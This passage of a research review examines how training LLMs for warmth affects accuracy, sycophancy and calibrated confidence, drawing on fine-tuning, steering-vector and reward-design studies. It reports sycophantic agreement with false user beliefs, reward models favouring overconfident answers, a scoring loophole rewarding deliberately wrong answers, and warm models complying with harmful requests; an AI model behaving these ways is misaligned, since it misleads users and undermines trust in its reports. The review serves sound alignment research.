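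The choice of tests also makes the results harder to interpret. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice questions because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the format. The mathematics scores seem especially unreliable. Llama-8B started at 39% on GSM8K in the study by Shi and colleagues, but scored 77% in the earlier study, where it reasoned step by step. A 14-point drop from such a low baseline may reflect how the model formats its answers more than its ability.

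The trained models also probably took these tests under a system prompt that told them not to use emotional language. Shi and colleagues say they used this prompt to test their reinforcement learning, and Llama's starting scores in the fine-tuning experiment match its scores under that prompt on ten of eleven tests. If so, the prompt discouraged the warmth whose effects the tests were supposed to measure.

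Llama-8B appears in both studies, with fairly similar results. On plain questions, the earlier study found it only 0.3 points less accurate after warm training. On the three shared sets, Shi and colleagues found the warm version about 2 points less accurate than the one trained on original replies. The model's large loss of accuracy in the earlier study came when users were sad, and Shi and colleagues' comparison included no sad users and none of the larger models.

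Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth itself may lower accuracy. When they gave the earlier study's warm prompt to a Llama that had not been fine-tuned for warmth, its score fell from 55% to 43% on MedQA and from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 to 2 points on the same tests. Forgetting can't explain these losses, since no training took place. But the comparison prompt, unlike the warm one, told the models to focus on accuracy, so part of the loss may come from dropping that instruction.

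The most likely explanation is that further training on ordinary chats can make small models less accurate whatever the tone, and that warmth can add to the loss by an amount that varies widely with the model and the user. The evidence against warmth is stronger for Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, whose cold versions did well, than for the 8-billion-parameter models. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than the best current ones, so the size of the losses may not carry over. To settle the question, researchers could train larger models on neutral and warm rewrites of the same conversations, then test both versions with sad and mistaken users.

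### Matching the data and the tone to the task

If the mismatch between conversations and tests causes the losses, training on data that resembles the tests should reduce them. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from ten sources, several of which were the training portions of the same tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one with the tone adapted to the prompt. In the adaptive set, about 40% of replies were direct (for mathematics, logic and law), 29% professional (for medicine and safety), 17% warm (for mental health) and 15% firm (for users with mistaken or leading views).

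The accuracy losses on factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA nearly disappeared, averaging 0.6 points with uniformly warm replies and 1.9 with adaptive ones. Two of these three datasets contributed no training examples, so the result can't simply be due to practice on the tests.

But this dataset was less than a third the size of the other, so the models had less training and less opportunity to forget. That may partly explain the result, though Shi and colleagues treat the small size as making it more impressive. They also had no neutral version of the matched data, so the experiment can't show the effect of warmth itself on accuracy.

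Adaptive tone had a clearer advantage on MASK, a test of belief honesty. The test first checks what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by asking for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. The scores below are the percentage of 125 cases in which the model was honest.

| Model | Untrained | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
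|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 42 | 70 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 65 | 68 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 57 | 72 | 55 | 62 |

Uniform warmth did worse than adaptive tone in all six comparisons. Two of the differences, 3 and 7 points, could easily be chance with so few cases, but the other four are 15 points or more. This is the best evidence in the study that being warm to everyone itself makes models perform worse. The adaptive models may have gained partly by refusing to write the false articles, since the scoring had a separate category for refusals and evasive replies. Refusing would still be useful, but it's different from learning to answer honestly and kindly.

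Neither tone reduced sycophancy much. Shi and colleagues measured it with questions about philosophy, politics and language research, in which the user first states an opinion. Every version of every model chose the user's opinion more than 90% of the time. The best result came from Llama after adaptive training on the matched data, which raised the share of answers that differed from the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so siding with the user is a less serious fault than affirming a false medical claim.

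Adaptive training also didn't reliably make models warm when they were supposed to be. On mental-health questions, all three models scored lower for empathy after adaptive training on ShareGPT than before it. Llama fell from 3.5 to 3.4 out of 5, while uniform warmth training raised it to 4.3. With the matched data, which had 800 mental-health examples, the adaptive models scored between 3.6 and 3.7, about the same as the uniformly warm ones. A model probably needs many emotional conversations in its training data to learn when to be warm.

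Finally, Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the test questions for two of the models. Before warm training, Llama's accuracy on a medical reasoning test fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. After warm training on the matched data, it fell by only 4 points. So emotional remarks can make a model less accurate even without warm training, and warm training doesn't have to make this worse.

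### Rewarding a model for empathy

Reinforcement learning might be riskier than imitating examples, because the model can find its own ways to score well. In a small trial, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 prompts from emotional conversations. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and a second model judged how well each reply understood the user's situation, how warmly it was worded and whether it met the user's unspoken needs. The reward combined these three scores using their harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. A smaller term rewarded general quality, including accuracy, but the judge had no answer key to check replies against.

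Empathy on the mental-health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but the TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and belief honesty fell from 26% to 20%. Scores on MedQA, TruthfulQA and the mathematics test hardly changed. The drop in honesty amounts to about eight cases, and the researchers did only one training run, with no comparison run that rewarded something other than empathy, so the trial can't show that the empathy reward caused the losses. Still, a judge's impression of accuracy was not enough to prevent them, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

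### Difficult users and friendly replies

Cheung and Yang tried to keep the warmth and remove one of its drawbacks by changing the users in the training data. In ordinary friendly conversations, a warm assistant usually does what the user wants, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. They had GPT-4o rewrite ShareGPT conversations so that the users were low in agreeableness (sceptical, blunt and hard to win over) and the assistant was warm and calming without giving in.

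Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested how often each complied with harmful requests. All four complied less often after this training than after ordinary warm training, both with direct requests and with prompts designed to trick them. Three of the eight differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Cheung and Yang rewrote only the users' messages, the models became safer but not reliably warmer. When they rewrote both sides, all four models were warmer than before training, although Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as they did from ordinary warm training. The method also lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

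The safety problem that Cheung and Yang set out to fix didn't appear in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times higher, which could explain why their models lost more of their original safety training. Their scoring is also crude. It detects refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a model trained to be gentle may use more often even when it goes on to help.

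They didn't test factual accuracy or agreement with false beliefs, so their method hasn't yet been shown to solve the problem in the other two studies. A similar dataset could do so if it contained users who insist on something false and assistants who kindly correct them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

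### What happened to the models' stated confidence

All three studies measured outcomes such as accuracy, agreement or refusals, but none measured stated confidence, so the published error rates can't show whether warm training makes a model overconfident. Suppose warm training lowers a calibrated model's accuracy from 80% to 73%. The model has become overconfident if its stated confidence stays at 80%, but it is still calibrated if its confidence also falls to 73%.

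Some of the examples suggest that confidence does change. Rocher and colleagues quote two answers about whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model said yes and called the evidence "overwhelming". The warm model said that there were "lots of differing opinions", which makes a well-established fact sound doubtful. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm model admitted that there was no definitive proof but made the false claim sound plausible by saying that declassified documents supported it. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often it happens.

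Refusals to answer are the closest available measure of expressed doubt. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report that Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical questions before warm training and 50 afterwards. Llama-8B's refusals fell from 708 to 56, but Mistral-Small's rose from 60 to 91. They found refusals by searching for phrases, including "as an AI", so the totals may include answers that merely contained a disclaimer. They also excluded these replies from the medical accuracy scores. The two Llama models may have become too willing to answer, or may just have dropped a stock phrase. Asking the original and warm versions for a probability with each answer would show whether changes in their confidence matched changes in their accuracy.

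## Studies of whether models represent warmth and confidence separately

Fine-tuning a model for warmth changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether warmth and reliability are linked inside the model. Some researchers look for such links in the model's activations. If warmth and stated confidence overlap there, making a model warmer will probably also change how sure it sounds. Nobody seems to have measured that overlap directly. The closest studies found that warmth overlaps with sycophancy, and that a model's stated confidence is partly separate from its internal signs that an answer is correct.

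### Steering vectors and the angle between them

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its activations for a word, or piece of a word, can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, one for each number. To compute a steering vector for warmth, researchers run the model on a set of warm replies and a set of cold ones, and average the activations for each set at one layer. The vector is the difference between the averages:

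*u* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Researchers can add any multiple of *u*, or subtract it to make the model colder. The model's weights, which training adjusts, stay the same.

The vector is an average, so it can summarize the individual examples poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how closely the difference within each pair of examples aligns with the vector.

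Researchers usually measure how closely two directions align by the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of the model Qwen2.5-7B almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore a substantial overlap, even though the angle is more than 70 degrees.

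Suppose that warmth and some other trait have vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. In the plane that contains both, the other trait can be *v* = (1, 0) and warmth *u* = (0.6, 0.8). A push of 1 along *u* also moves the activations 0.6 along *v*. To prevent this, a researcher can subtract the part of *u* that lies along *v*, called its projection:

*u* − 0.6*v* = (0, 0.8)

Adding this new vector leaves the other trait's coordinate unchanged. But it moves the activations only 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) along the original warmth direction, so the vector loses about a third of its effect on warmth unless the researcher scales it up. Removing the overlap in this way is called orthogonalisation.

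The overlap between two vectors only roughly predicts how much steering with one will affect the other trait. *PERSONA* (2026) tested vectors for nervousness and carelessness that had a correlation of 0.601, almost the same overlap as in the example. Steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, but the side effect was 18% of the main effect, not the 60% that the overlap would suggest.

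### Warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warm but not sycophantic, a combination a therapy chatbot should have. They had newer models write replies to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, with instructions to keep the facts, the recommendation, the degree of agreement and the certainty the same at every level. They derived the warmth vector from the very warm and very cold replies.

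The researchers measured each trait by giving the model questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the trait, and counting how often the model gave that answer the higher probability.

| Steering | Preferred the sycophantic answer | Preferred the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
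| Both, orthogonalised (two methods) | 51.5% | 42.0% and 43.0% |

Making the model less sycophantic reduced its warmth by 35 points, and adding the ordinary warmth vector restored only 3.5 of them. Orthogonalised steering left the model warmer at the same level of sycophancy, but still almost 20 points below where it started.

Adding warmth alone hardly changed sycophancy. This is only weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because the model already preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and its warmth rose by only 4.5 points. Steering often adds little to a trait that a model already shows strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) puts such traits in a separate category, "natural".

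The overlap probably doesn't come from warm examples that agreed with mistaken users. In 503 of the prompts, the correct reply contradicted the user, and a check by GPT-6 Astra found no reply at any level of warmth that endorsed the user's mistake. But the sycophancy examples came from an existing dataset, and Ogasawara and colleagues think that some examples show both warmth and sycophancy. They also found few examples in the region of the activation space where a reply would be warm and not sycophantic, and subtracting one direction from another can't make up for that shortage.

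Part of the improvement from orthogonalising is also hard to explain. The researchers' formulas rewrite the activations so that each trait has its own coordinate. One of their two methods seems to add a fixed amount to each coordinate, which is equivalent to adding the ordinary steering vectors to the original activations. If so, the rise from 30% to 42% must have another cause, such as a different step size. The second method differs from ordinary steering because it sets each coordinate to a target value.

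Ogasawara and colleagues tested orthogonalising on other pairs of traits by varying the strength of one trait and measuring how much the other's score moved. For pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, their second method cut this interference by almost half on average. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of only 0.028, but under ordinary steering they still interfered about 20% to 40% as much as the strongly overlapping pairs, so nearly perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent behaviour. On a newer model, Qwen 3 8B, the second method gave more control than ordinary steering when the other trait was low, and less when it was high.

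Choosing between two prepared answers is also easier than writing a kind and honest reply. The researchers confirmed some results on free text for traits such as power-seeking, but not for warmth. The very cold replies expressed contempt or rejection, so the vector mostly separates kindness from hostility. Making a polite chatbot friendlier is a much smaller change and might involve a different direction.

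### Warmth and competence as axes of personality

Warmth and competence, two dimensions from social psychology, also appear in at least one model's activations. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B play characters at opposite ends of 385 scales, such as joyful to miserable, and computed a vector for each scale. They then compared the similarities between these vectors with the similarities between the same scales in 77 million human ratings of fictional characters. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.77.

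The 385 vectors varied most along two directions. The first accounted for 37% of the variation and separated knowledgeable, precise characters from ignorant, vague ones. The second accounted for 22% and separated warm, friendly characters from cold, unfriendly ones.

Principal component analysis always produces perpendicular directions, whatever the data, so this result isn't evidence that the model keeps warmth and competence apart. A single scale can still involve both directions, just as a town can be both north and east of another. Geng and colleagues also didn't steer the model, so their results don't show that it uses these directions when it writes.

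Competence here describes a character's personality, not whether an answer is right. The researchers ran characters' lines through the model and compared the resulting profiles with human ratings. In one error, the confident lines of Denny Crane, a television lawyer, produced a profile of someone focused and precise, though people had rated him as absent-minded and in decline. The model's activations reflected how sure he sounded rather than how able he was.

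### Several kinds of empathy

A single "warmth vector" may also be too simple. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides empathy into emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's situation, and questions that invite the person to say more. It computes a vector for each in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Pair | Cosine, across the three models |
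|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and questions | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.32 to −0.25 |
| Questions and interpretations | −0.53 to −0.45 |

The negative cosines mean that steering a model towards one kind of empathy can steer it away from another. But side effects also appeared where the vectors were nearly perpendicular. Steering Llama towards questions raised its score for questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.23. Ha and colleagues suggest that the questions displaced the emotional reactions because a reply has limited space. Friendly remarks could displace a caveat in the same way, even if warmth and confidence were completely separate in the activations.

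The researchers also tried prompts that gave the model a persona. These changed its empathy scores substantially, but the three empathy vectors captured only about 3% of the resulting change in activations (measured by squared size). A developer therefore can't assume that prompting and steering have the same side effects.

### Agreeableness and accuracy

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, computed vectors for the Big Five personality traits. The vector for agreeableness, which covers empathy, kindness and trust, had a cosine of 0.37 with openness, 0.33 with conscientiousness and −0.55 with neuroticism. Making all five vectors perpendicular made steering much weaker, so the researchers removed the overlap only between pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that related traits share components that a model needs to write coherently, and that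 removing these components pushes the model's activations outside their normal range.

If some of the overlap between warmth and confidence comes from how people write, subtracting confidence from a warmth vector may mean that it no longer produces natural warmth.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether steering lowered three models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning. They conclude that the models kept their general abilities, but they don't discuss a pattern in their results for agreeableness.

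| Model and test | Unsteered | More agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 69.3% | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 72.0% | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Ministral-8B, ARC | 83% | 75% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B, MMLU | 67.6% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC | 80% | 77% | 81% |

In five of the six rows, the model did worse when it was more agreeable and better when it was less agreeable. Steering in any direction tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, so the drops alone are weak evidence and the gains are more informative. The researchers steered each model up and down on all five traits, and for Ministral and Gemma, lowering agreeableness was the only one of the ten changes that raised both scores. Most of the differences are only a point or two and could be chance, but they are in the same direction as those in the fine-tuning experiments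 in which warm training made models less accurate. As with the warm system prompts, forgetting can't be the cause.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Most of these models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Anthropic has studied a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as "happy" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They stress that the resulting vectors don't imply that Claude feels anything.

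The vectors affect what Claude writes, including how often it is sycophantic. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post that summarises the study, the vectors linked to sycophancy include "loving", "happy" and "calm". Suppressing positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Llama 2 similarly lost warmth when Ogasawara and colleagues made it less sycophantic. Since Claude shows the trade-off too, the problem isn't confined to small, old models.

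The "loving" vector was active on all twelve of Sofroniew and colleagues' emotional test messages, including ones about an eviction notice, a dead dog and a daughter's first steps. This might help explain why models withhold more criticism from users who mention their feelings, since the user's message could activate the vector, which could make the reply more sycophantic.

The study also lists the words that some of the vectors most directly make more or less likely. The five that the "loving" vector suppressed most included "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which people use mainly to avoid endorsing a claim, often someone else's. A model with a strong "loving" activation might therefore be slower to question what the user has told it, which is closer to sycophancy than to overconfidence in its own answers.

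This is weak evidence because the list shows only a few words from a large vocabulary. It also reflects the vector's direct effect on the next word, which later layers could change before Claude writes anything. Counting such words in replies written with and without the vector would be a better test.

### Hedging as a direction

Models also have directions for expressed doubt. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a model's average activations on the trivia questions it answered with the most hedging and subtracted its average activations on those it answered with the least. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding this vector made answers more hedged and subtracting it made them less hedged. A vector from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

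They compared this hedging with semantic uncertainty, which is how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question many times. If a model names a different city each time, it is uncertain, however firmly it words each answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between hedging and semantic uncertainty ranged from 0.59 on one set of questions, where the model's wording was a reasonable guide to its uncertainty, to 0.05 on another, where it was almost useless as a guide.

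Ji and colleagues then used the vector to adjust each answer's hedging to match its semantic uncertainty. Averaged over the three sets, the share of questions answered wrongly and confidently fell from 32% to 22% for Llama and from 47% to 29% for Mistral-7B. The share answered correctly fell by about 2 points for both models. Part of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, as Llama declined 28% instead of 19%, and Mistral 21% instead of 8%.

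The vector comes from short factual answers, where hedges have little to do with tact. It would be useful to know whether the same vector becomes more active when a model softens criticism. If it does, training a model to be gentler could also make it sound less sure of its facts. If tactful hedges have their own direction, developers might be able to adjust how much doubt a model expresses without changing its tact.

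A model's numerical confidence also has a direction, which can't be just a tendency to hedge. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering raised and lowered a model's confidence ratings, even though no answer in the data contained hedging words like "maybe" or "perhaps". *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar direction using problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. From the middle layers onward, steering along it could raise stated confidence to about the top of the rating scale.

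### Stated confidence and being right

A direction in a model's activations can control its stated confidence without containing information about whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found one direction in Qwen2.5-7B that predicted how often the model would get a question right and another that predicted its stated confidence. The cosine between them was below 0.04. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether an answer was likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence barely reflected this.

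A second method, which subtracted averages, as is done to compute a steering vector, gave different angles. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy rose as high as 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed. The angle between two traits therefore depends on the prompt and the method, and a single cosine for warmth and confidence would mean little unless both were reported.

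Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The models gave their ratings without any information about this second step.

Kumaran measured how often an answer the model later showed had a higher rating than one it withheld, and how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one (chance is 50% for both). Across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt, the first figure averaged 16 percentage points higher than the second.

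This gap could arise simply because a model shows an answer whenever its confidence is above some threshold, which would make its confidence predict that decision better than it predicts the truth. To test this, Kumaran used the probability that a model gave to its chosen option, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in the four models that answered without reasoning first. The part of stated confidence that this probability couldn't explain still predicted the decision (a median of 64%) but not correctness (49%). So stated confidence seems to partly reflect a willingness to stand by an answer that isn't based on evidence for it.

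The activations of Gemma 4 31B support this. Just after the model answered, before it received the second prompt, its activations predicted with a score of 94% whether it would show the answer, but with a score of only 66% whether the answer was right. The directions for showing the answer and for being right were roughly perpendicular. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

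Warm training could change this willingness without changing what a model knows. An eager, helpful manner might make a model more willing to stand by any answer, while a gentle manner might make it less willing. Eagerness may explain why the two Llama models declined far fewer medical questions after warm training. Running Kumaran's experiment on a model before and after warm training could test this.

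### The missing measurement

No published study seems to report the angle between a warmth vector and a vector for stated confidence. The overlap between warmth and sycophancy is only a stand-in for that measurement, and it could mislead in either direction. A warmer model might agree with users more often but correctly lower its stated confidence when it does. Another might keep its original answers but state them too confidently.

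Most of the materials for a direct test already exist. Ogasawara and colleagues computed their warmth vector from replies meant to express the same certainty at every level of warmth, so any overlap with a confidence vector would be less likely to come from warm replies that sounded surer. A researcher could compute both vectors at the same layer of one model, then add the warmth vector while the model answers questions with known answers. They could then measure which of three things changes: the model's stated confidence, its internal signal of accuracy, or its share of right answers.

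Even a clean result would not settle how to train a model. Steering usually adds a fixed vector at one or a few layers, while fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and may produce warmth in another way. The warmth and confidence vectors could be perpendicular in the original model but overlap after training, particularly if the training examples are both warm and confident. Recomputing both vectors after warmth training would show whether they had changed in this way. It would also be worth doing this on a large recent model, since nearly all the measured angles come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

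## Methods for training a model to state its confidence accurately

Developers can train a model to give a number or a phrase that matches how often its answers are right. This training usually has to undo some effects of earlier training on human preferences, which tends to make models sound more confident and agree more with users. Nearly all calibration methods don't account for tone, and those that score the conclusions a reader draws could teach a model to use warmth as a sign of confidence.

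### Why preference training favours assured answers

Preference training uses a reward model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to answers that state more confidence. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. One test compared two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when both were copies of the worse answer.

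A chatbot trained with such a reward model earns more reward by always claiming high confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models mostly gave high confidence scores after preference training but used more of the scale before it. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the bias probably comes from how raters respond to wording. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier work that attributes the bias to preference data in which raters reject hedged replies.

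Greater confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. Ordinary preference training lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error in 9 of 12 combinations of question set and prompting style, although Leng and colleagues write that calibration got worse. On CommonsenseQA, the model's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. Adding the calibration error to the accuracy suggests that its average confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed.

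The researchers propose two remedies. The first attaches high and low scores to both answers in each pair, then trains the reward model to prefer the high score on the better answer and the low score on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, *m* is a running average of past rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and an answer that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8.

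On CommonsenseQA, the second remedy cut Llama's calibration error from 17 points to 5 without lowering its accuracy. But a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one only 58% of the time, the same as before, so the model had mostly learned to be less confident overall.

Neither remedy checks answers against an answer key or controls for tone. If a reward model scores warm replies above average, those replies will receive a bonus for high confidence, even if they are no more accurate. The second remedy could then reduce overconfidence on average while tying confidence to warmth.

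### Why it also favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a modest bias in the reward can become a large one in the chatbot. An idealised version of preference training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is how strongly the training favours high-reward replies.

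Suppose a user says that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1975, and the model agrees 20% of the time before preference training. Agreeing replies get a reward 0.5 higher than replies that give the right year, 1973. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing, which start at 0.25, by e^(0.5*β*). With *β* = 2 the model agrees 40% of the time, and with *β* = 4 it agrees 65% of the time. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7% with *β* = 4, so a model that reliably gives the right answer is much less vulnerable to this reward bias.

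To measure how often real reward models have this bias, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave a higher average score to the agreeing replies on 30% to 40% of prompts, and to the correcting replies on the rest.

The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic when the reward was higher for agreement, and less sycophantic when it was higher for correction.

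Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive and saves face, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as when chatbot users rate their own conversations. The researchers haven't tested this prediction.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the Opera House example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the bias exactly. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model this way. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which may have trouble distinguishing neutrality from a soft endorsement. The penalty doesn't depend on tone, so the reply "Easy one to mix up!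 It was 1973" would not be penalized.

### Why a squared-error reward makes honest confidence best

The Brier score penalises a stated confidence *q* by (*q* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time:

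| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Saying 95% saves a little on the right answers but costs much more on the wrong ones.

If the error were not squared, the penalty would be the distance between *q* and *z*, and the model would learn to claim certainty. For example, when the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a penalty a "proper scoring rule" if, like the Brier score, it is lowest on average for an honest probability.

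The formula doesn't depend on tone, so the best confidence to state for an answer is the same in a warm reply as in a neutral one, provided the answer is equally likely to be right. But a model trained to state its confidence only in neutral replies may lose its calibration when a developer later makes it warm.

### Adding calibration to the correctness reward

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence pays no penalty at all, while an honest attempt that is right 70% of the time costs 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for being right:

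reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

When the model states *q* = *p*, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². The honest attempt now earns 0.49 and the deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence, which scores 0, becomes the better choice.

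The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
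|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness only, with a second model to rate confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error to 21 points, which is still large. The trained model could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

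The model had learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell just 3 points, from 37 to 34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward, written as 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 38 points to 5, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

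They also trained a model to write a fixed marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, when it could still look something up. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Under this scoring, the model scores higher on average with the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%, so the marker has a fairly definite meaning, unlike "perhaps".

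Accuracy rose from 18% to 29% with this training, but part of the gain may come from better formatting. The share of replies with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%, and a reply without one would be hard to mark as correct.

Both groups ignored tone. They checked short answers against a key, so friendly remarks earned nothing and cost nothing.

### Giving the answer and the confidence separate rewards

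Calibration training can lower accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Calibration requires the model's average confidence to fall, but training for accuracy raises it if the model tends to be surer of its right answers, because those answers become more probable.

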